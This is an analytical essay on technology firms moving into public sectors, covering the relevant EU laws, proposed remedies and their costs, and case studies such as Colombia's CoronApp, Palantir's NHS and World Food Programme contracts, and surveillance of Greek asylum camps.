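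The point about markets is the strongest. Even if five cloud companies competed fairly for every hospital's business, doctors might still lose control over how they record and treat illness. The point about rights is weaker now than in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, because the final text covers some decisions about welfare and health care.

### Which laws could reach a newcomer

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities, or firms acting for them, use them to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including health care. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This is close to what Taylor wants, since the duty depends on the task and not on who performs it. But the Act covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary records platform. It entered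 into force in August 2024, and most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU's medical device rules, which have applied since 2021, also depend on what a product is meant to do. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment must meet safety and performance requirements, whether the maker is an established medical supplier or a search company. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it, so the rules cover a diagnostic app but not the cloud service it runs on.

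The European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025 and will start to apply in March 2027, but its main rules on reusing health data will not apply until 2029. Companies will then be able to apply to public bodies for permits to use health data for approved purposes, such as research and product development. This would give public bodies the kind of check that Sharon recommends, since firms would have to meet conditions first, but it would also give technology firms a regular way to obtain health data.

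Procurement law reaches further than any of these when a government buys something, because the buyer can write a contract with an end date, a right to export data and a duty to publish. It has little effect without a purchase, as with Apple and Google's software. If Marda is right that firms create the demand they then meet, it also applies only after that demand exists. Firms may also help write the advice that buyers follow. Taylor reports that the World Economic Forum led the drafting of a 2019 British guide to buying AI, and that Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk contributed on an equal basis with the government.

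Competition law has the heaviest penalties. Anna Gerbrandy, a law professor at Utrecht University, calls it "a huge instrument" in CORDIS's *Can the ubiquitous power of big tech be curbed using competition law?* But according to *The Power of Big Tech Corporations as Modern Bigness*, competition law traditionally measures power in economic terms, while these companies also have political and social power. A generous discount to a health service might look like healthy competition even if it made the service dependent on the company.

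The Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission, without waiting for proof of abuse. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of global annual revenue, or 20% for repeat offences, as the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* explains. In April 2025 it issued the first fines under the Act, €500 million to Apple over its app store and €200 million to Meta over advertising and consent. Neither case concerned a public service, but the Act also makes gatekeepers open some operating system functions to other developers, which might have helped France when it wanted its own contact-tracing design. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services too.

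The Data Act may do the most to reduce dependence on cloud providers. Since September 2025 it has required them to help customers move to a competitor, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. A hospital that switched would still have to retrain its staff and rebuild its software, which may cost more than the charges.

These laws give regulators more legal tools than the 2023 commentary implies. But the ministry or hospital that wants a firm's services mostly decides whether to admit it, and may care more about this year's savings than about the sector's independence.

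### The authors' remedies

Taylor would hold firms to public-sector standards where people cannot opt out. Taylor would also make government explicitly responsible for what happens to data with population-wide effects, no matter who handles it. Watchdogs, parliamentary committees, data regulators and sector commissions would examine a technology when a firm proposes it, during planning and after it is running.

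Humanitarian aid offers a partial model. The Signal Code, a set of obligations that a human rights group published in 2018, applies one standard to every use of information in humanitarian work. Taylor reads this as making aid organisations fully responsible for the companies they bring in. Under the same rule, a ministry would be fully responsible for its contractors.

In *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, a study for the European Parliament, López Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022) found that EU law risked becoming fragmented. A platform may violate rights, build a monopoly and trade unfairly at the same time, but the law deals with each wrong separately. The researchers propose four benchmarks for data governance: it should protect and build up public goods and infrastructure, be inclusive, let people contest decisions and hold someone accountable for them, and show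 global responsibility. The Amazon agreement does badly on at least two, because the health service got nothing in return and the public could not read all the terms.

The study's most useful proposal for sector transgressions is to have sectoral and local organisations, such as associations, interest groups and municipalities, share oversight with overburdened central authorities. Patients' groups or teachers might notice small harms that a national data regulator would miss until many people had complained. But without money and access to contracts, these organisations would only collect complaints that nobody acted on.

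Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) restated the benchmarks for AI in *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*. They use the benchmarks to test whether different approaches, from treating data as a market good to data cooperatives and indigenous control of data, would redistribute power. The benchmarks are so broad that a firm with decades of experience in a field could fail all of them, so a regulator would still need some idea of sector transgression to recognise a newcomer's move.

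In September 2025 the group replied to commentaries on their paper with *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. They ask whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete, and how people might contest its capture and current limits. The title's broader scope is a sensible correction, since rules about data alone would not give a ministry its own servers or engineers.

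The final chapter of Taylor and Martin's book, written by Taylor, is titled "A system error has occurred: Reclaiming the public governance of technology". The title puts the fault in the system more than in individual firms, and "reclaiming" fits her 2021 view that only the state is powerful enough to stop harmful corporate action. This is difficult because the state already depends on the companies it would have to restrain.

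### What the remedies would cost

Technology firms can often start sooner than public bodies because they already have engineers and servers, and they can spread the cost over many customers. Britain's health secretary defended the Amazon agreement by saying that advice from Alexa would relieve "hard-working GPs and pharmacists". Schools and hospitals also look for digital help because they are short of staff. Taylor accepts that firms' contributions might outweigh the problems they cause, but she thinks we should then expect evidence of real public consent.

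EPICENTER's *Digital Revival* (2025), which makes a free-market case for revising EU digital law, argues that burdensome rules can discourage experiments and new technology. It covers the economy in general, so it doesn't show that lighter rules would improve public services. But its call for simpler GDPR compliance for small firms points to a problem with Taylor's approach. Public-sector standards would require lawyers and auditors that Amazon can afford but a small European competitor may not be able to. Strict standards could therefore leave governments with fewer alternatives to the firms they worry about.

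The other remedies have drawbacks too. A company that must go after five years will invest less or charge more, and staff will have to learn a new system when the company leaves. If contracts are public, some firms won't bid. Governments often struggle to hire the engineers that public infrastructure needs, and a ministry that builds its own system may end up with a worse one.

Taylor's condition that people cannot opt out limits some of these burdens. A ministry could buy payroll software in the ordinary way, while a firm that helped decide benefit claims would face disclosure and public scrutiny. The hardest cases are emergencies, when people cannot refuse a service and the government cannot wait for a public debate. The government could let a firm start at once on a contract that expires unless parliament renews it, but would have to pay for a replacement system while the first was still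 working.

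## What the case studies show in health, humanitarian aid and public administration

Most of the evidence for sector transgressions comes from short qualitative case studies. Taylor and Martin's book has thirteen chapters in 140 pages, and most of the chapters describe a country or company where technology had already entered a sector. The contributors usually know the place well and can explain how a firm got in, who invited it and which officials lost influence. The range of countries also shows how much the process varies.

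These studies cannot show how often technology firms' moves into new sectors go wrong, because a hospital that bought software and was satisfied with it would not have been given a chapter. They also cannot show what would have happened without the technology, and a health ministry that did badly with an app might have done worse with paper forms.

Some contributors took part in the events they describe. Eleftherios Chelioudakis, who wrote the Greek chapter, runs the organisation that brought the legal complaint at the centre of it. Two of the Colombian chapter's three authors, Juliana Valdés and Juan Diego Castañeda, had investigated the same app with López Solano for the Karisma Foundation, a digital rights group. Campaigners often obtain documents that nobody else has asked for, but they tend to look for failures, so it helps to compare their accounts with those of people who liked the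 technology.

### CoronApp in Colombia

López, Valdés and Castañeda (2021), in *Useless & Dangerous*, trace Colombia's official COVID-19 app to the Pope's visit in 2017. The National Institute of Health had adapted a Brazilian app from the 2016 Olympics so that people in the crowds could report symptoms. The adapted app received 936 reports, none of which was a public health event. In March 2020 the institute reissued it as CoronApp, and four days later it handed the source code to the National Digital Agency, which answers to the technology ministry.

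The app then expanded quickly. By early April it requested 19 phone permissions, up from nine, including exact location, contacts and Bluetooth. The government added contact tracing with a system from the Portuguese company Hyperlabs, but dropped it within days because it produced false alerts and had trouble with iPhones. Apple and Google's software was not yet available, so the government adopted a protocol from Singapore. It also added a "mobility passport", a code that showed the police whether the holder was allowed out and how risky their symptoms looked.

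The government offered prepaid phone customers a gigabyte of free data and 100 free minutes for downloading the app, according to INCLO's *Colombia*, a page by a network of civil liberties organisations. Downloads rose from one million in mid-April to 4.3 million by 2 May. In October, 65% of the people reporting symptoms had downloaded the app because the authorities made them do so to board a flight, although the regulation only recommended it.

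In Colombia's existing surveillance system, clinics report cases to their municipality, and the reports then move up through the regions to the national institute. CoronApp's alerts instead went first to the national institute, which had to pass them down to local teams that had not planned for them. Health authorities followed up only 22% of the alerts issued between June and September. Medellín's city government said in late November that it had never received an alert.

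The institute's director told Congress in June that the institute had no access to the contact-tracing data. In November the digital agency said that the contact-tracing function worked and that the institute managed the data, but the institute said it had never used the function and that it was out of production.

In their chapter for Taylor and Martin's book, the three researchers conclude that health professionals resisted the app and kept to their usual methods, and that no health authority ever properly used its data. The 2021 investigation used official documents, twelve information requests and technical tests, but included only three interviews, two with public health experts and one with a data analysis specialist. It is therefore better evidence of what institutions did than of what nurses and local officials thought.

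*CoronApp Strengthens FETP Efforts in Colombia*, an article by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is much more favourable. In Leticia, on the Brazilian border, the app's alerts revealed a cluster of 20 cases, and seven epidemiologists went there to test people, trace contacts and isolate the sick. In North Santander the app helped find 40 cases in a community where many people were at high risk.

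The CDC was praising a training programme that it had helped to set up, and it mentions two successes without saying how many alerts produced no result. Still, "never properly used" seems too strong for the symptom alerts, since epidemiologists evidently acted on some of them, though it is fair for the contact-tracing data. The CDC's count of nearly 11 million downloads by the end of June is weak evidence of use, because the digital agency later counted only 1.8 million active users, of whom 17% reported symptoms.

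The digital agency also built an app at the health institute's request, to replace the paper forms that contact tracers filled in and clerks then typed up. The agency delivered this app, CoronApp Médicos, in July 2020, and it worked without an internet connection. The government's compulsory tracing programme, which began in August, included it but not the public app. The same agency developed both, which suggests that letting outsiders decide what health software should do caused more of the trouble than letting them build it.

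CoronApp is an awkward example for a theory about firms because a ministry, a state agency and the president's office pushed it, and Hyperlabs was only briefly a supplier. Under the 2022 definition, which requires a commercial actor, it isn't a sector transgression. It looks more like a dispute between two parts of the state, one of which had begun to act like a technology company.

Valle Corona, a regional app in the same investigation, fits the definition better. Help People, a local cloud company that had never worked in health, built it and gave it to the government of Valle del Cauca for free. The company then processed all the personal data and kept adding functions. The region's technology department used the app to draw a 50-metre boundary around the home of anyone who tested positive, and reported those who crossed it to the police and the municipality. The health department said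 it relied "exclusively" on the official national sources for its own surveillance. Another company, LidaRit, supplied a contact-tracing app that the region promoted for a few days in April 2020. By May, LidaRit was offering it to businesses.

### Palantir and the English health service

CoronApp lost its relevance, but Palantir's pandemic work for the National Health Service (NHS) in England led to a long-term contract. Palantir, best known for supplying intelligence agencies and armed forces, began working on the NHS's COVID-19 data store in March 2020 for a nominal £1. That December, it received a two-year contract worth about £23 million.

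In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to supply a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, values the contract at up to £330 million over seven years. In an April 2026 Commons debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *NHS Federated Data Platform*, a speaker put the figure at close to £500 million.

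The platform connects a hospital's existing records so that staff can see them together, for example to match a patient who needs surgery with a free operating theatre. Powell (2026) explains in the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that each hospital trust remains the legal controller of its own data. Trusts remove names and NHS numbers before they share data nationally.

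Critics quoted in the briefing worry about lock-in, the fairness of the procurement and whether Palantir's activities and values fit those of the NHS. The last worry nearly repeats the wording on misalignment in the 2022 definition. Taylor and Martin's book has no chapter on England, but the case tests their idea well because an outsider arrived in an emergency, charged almost nothing and stayed. NHS England and Palantir reply that the 2023 award followed a competition and that the contract includes safeguards against lock-in. Both replies are relevant, but Palantir had an obvious advantage in the competition because it had already spent three years working with NHS data.

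The NHS had committed to Palantir for three years from March 2024, so it had a chance to leave when that period ended, and two parliamentary committees recommended that it not extend the contract. A government review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Hegarty (2026) in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, a post for the campaign group Foxglove. Hegarty answers that the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the NHS ends it.

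If he is right, the government was less trapped than the review implied. Four months is also a poor measure of dependence, since few organisations could replace any large computer system that fast. Ministers had known the date since they signed, so the finding may reflect late planning as much as Palantir's power.

In November 2026 James Frith, a health minister, told MPs that the government would keep Palantir until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against "over-dependence". A new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, but Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. If the tender starts in October 2027, it would finish in April 2029, at about the time the two-year extension ends, so the NHS might need the bridging support anyway.

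Other government plans will make leaving harder. In *NHS: Databases*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, another health minister, Zubir Ahmed (2026), repeated the expectation that every NHS provider and regional planning board would join the platform and start using its main tools by 2028/29. The last hospitals to join would therefore be learning the system just as the contract ended. This is good evidence for Taylor's account of infrastructural power.

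Dependence might be acceptable if the system helps patients, but the evidence on that is unsettled. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to 'no improvement'*, reports NHS figures showing that one of Palantir's tools cut hospital delays by as much as 28%, against findings that it had made no difference. The 28% is the best result, not the typical one. The £777 million in benefits that the government cites in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *NHS: Databases* page is a projection. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029, so ministers may have to choose the next supplier without it.

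Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* that Frith told MPs mistrust of the company was leading people to opt out of sharing their data, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. An opt-out keeps a patient's records out of research and planning but does not change Palantir's contract. Patients who object to the company can therefore make NHS data less useful without putting much pressure on Palantir, which broadly fits Taylor's argument about consumer pressure.

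### Food aid and "aidwashing"

Palantir has also worked with the UN's World Food Programme since 2019, in a partnership reportedly worth $45 million over five years. The agency defended the deal at the time by saying that it would keep control of its data, that Palantir would receive nothing identifying individual recipients, and that the company could not exploit the data commercially. These assurances answer the privacy complaint, but not Taylor's question about whom a refugee could hold responsible if the analysis went wrong.

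Aaron Martin, one of the book's editors, focuses more on what the company gains. Martin (2023) argues in *Aidwashing surveillance* that surveillance firms use charitable projects and partnerships with aid agencies to improve their reputations and distract the public from misconduct, a practice he calls "aidwashing". His two main examples, according to the journal editors Spiller and Newell in their introduction to the article, are Palantir's partnership with the food agency and Clearview AI's involvement in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. Clearview AI, whose software identifies people from photographs of their faces, donated its services.

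Aidwashing and sector transgression are separate problems. A company could improve its reputation with a donation that no aid agency relied on, or make itself indispensable to an agency without anyone outside noticing. Martin's argument depends partly on motive, which is hard to establish from outside. But a company can benefit from a UN agency's good name whatever its motives, and an agency choosing a partner could reasonably count that benefit as part of what it gives the company in return.

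Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, note that the food agency's partnership is still active despite objections from privacy activists and donors. They take this as a sign that such objections cannot stop these collaborations, but it may only show that the agency found the logistics software useful enough to put up with the criticism. They also mention that the agency disclosed in June 2026 that its registration system in Gaza had been breached, affecting the data of more than two million people. The breach shows how dangerous such records can be, but it isn't evidence about Palantir's logistics platform.

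Martin and Tsui's larger worry is that aid agencies will rely more on technology companies now that the United States has cut its aid budget, because automation seems like a way to stretch the remaining money. Access Now's *Private tech, humanitarian problems* is critical of the companies, but it cites data showing that humanitarian organisations still don't essentially rely on them as main partners in complex crises. The food agency's partnership may therefore be an early case of such reliance or just an unusual one.

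### Greek asylum camps and the coast guard

Greece's asylum ministry used two systems, Hyperion and Centaur, to watch asylum seekers in a camp. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Homo Digitalis*, the systems involved biometric monitoring, drones and cameras with software that analyses movement. Private vendors supplied the technology, and EU money helped pay for Greece's surveillance of migrants. The fund supports the organisation Homo Digitalis, which Chelioudakis runs. Under its earlier name, the fund also published the Tilburg group's 2022 report.

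Homo Digitalis complained to the Greek data protection authority in 2022. In April 2024 the authority fined the ministry €175,000 for not properly assessing the risks to people's data and not cooperating fully with the inquiry. The decision is stronger evidence than a campaigner's account because a regulator investigated independently.

Data protection law can therefore restrain these systems, though the argument that firms use privacy as a way into new sectors might suggest otherwise. But the authority fined the ministry that bought the technology, not the vendors. The ruling also didn't settle whether an asylum camp should be run like a high-security site, so a ministry with better paperwork might keep the same cameras.

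A second Greek case went less well for the complainants. Chelioudakis (2026), in *Beyond the Border*, begins with a 2019 Frontex tender for a company to monitor social media and predict migration. Frontex cancelled it within two months, after journalists and civil society groups questioned its legality. In February 2022 a researcher found that the Greek coast guard was buying similar software as part of a €726,000 computer upgrade partly funded by the EU. The specification included bots that could imitate human users and the ability to store whole conversations from Telegram groups of up to 10,000 people.

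The data protection authority opened an investigation that same month. The coast guard still awarded the contract to two Greek companies in September 2022, received the software in March 2023 and made the last payment that November. In July 2026, more than two years after that payment, the investigation was still open, and the public did not know whether the coast guard had ever used the software.

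The coast guard's suppliers are a doubtful case of transgression in the Tilburg group's sense. Coast guards already watch people, so a company that sells them surveillance software is not obviously bringing outside values into their work. The camp is a better example, because an asylum system also has a duty to protect the people in it, and security technology can lead it to neglect that duty. In both cases, though, a public authority wrote the specification and wanted the technology it bought.

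### Misalignment without dependence

Grace Mutung'u's chapter on Kenya comes closer to the pattern the theory predicts. Technology firms worked with security agencies during the pandemic, healthcare professionals lost influence, and many of the surveillance practices outlasted the emergency. She accepts that the measures were effective in controlling the health crisis, but objects to who held power and what happened to vulnerable people. Yilma found that aid agencies in Ethiopia played the role that firms played in Kenya.

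The cases support the claims that technology projects can push aside a field's own experts, most clearly in Colombia and Kenya, and that emergency measures can outlast the emergency. They offer less support for the idea that firms are the main force behind these projects. Colombian officials, Greek ministries and Ethiopia's foreign donors all wanted technology for their own reasons, which also weakens Marda's argument that companies create the demand.

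The two parts of the group's definition, misalignment with a sector and infrastructural power within it, are hard to combine. CoronApp was so badly misaligned with the health system that doctors and local officials could ignore it. Palantir's platform has lasted partly because it works with records hospitals already keep and helps with jobs they already do. A firm gains infrastructural power by fitting into a field's daily work, so the most obviously misaligned newcomers may be the easiest to remove.
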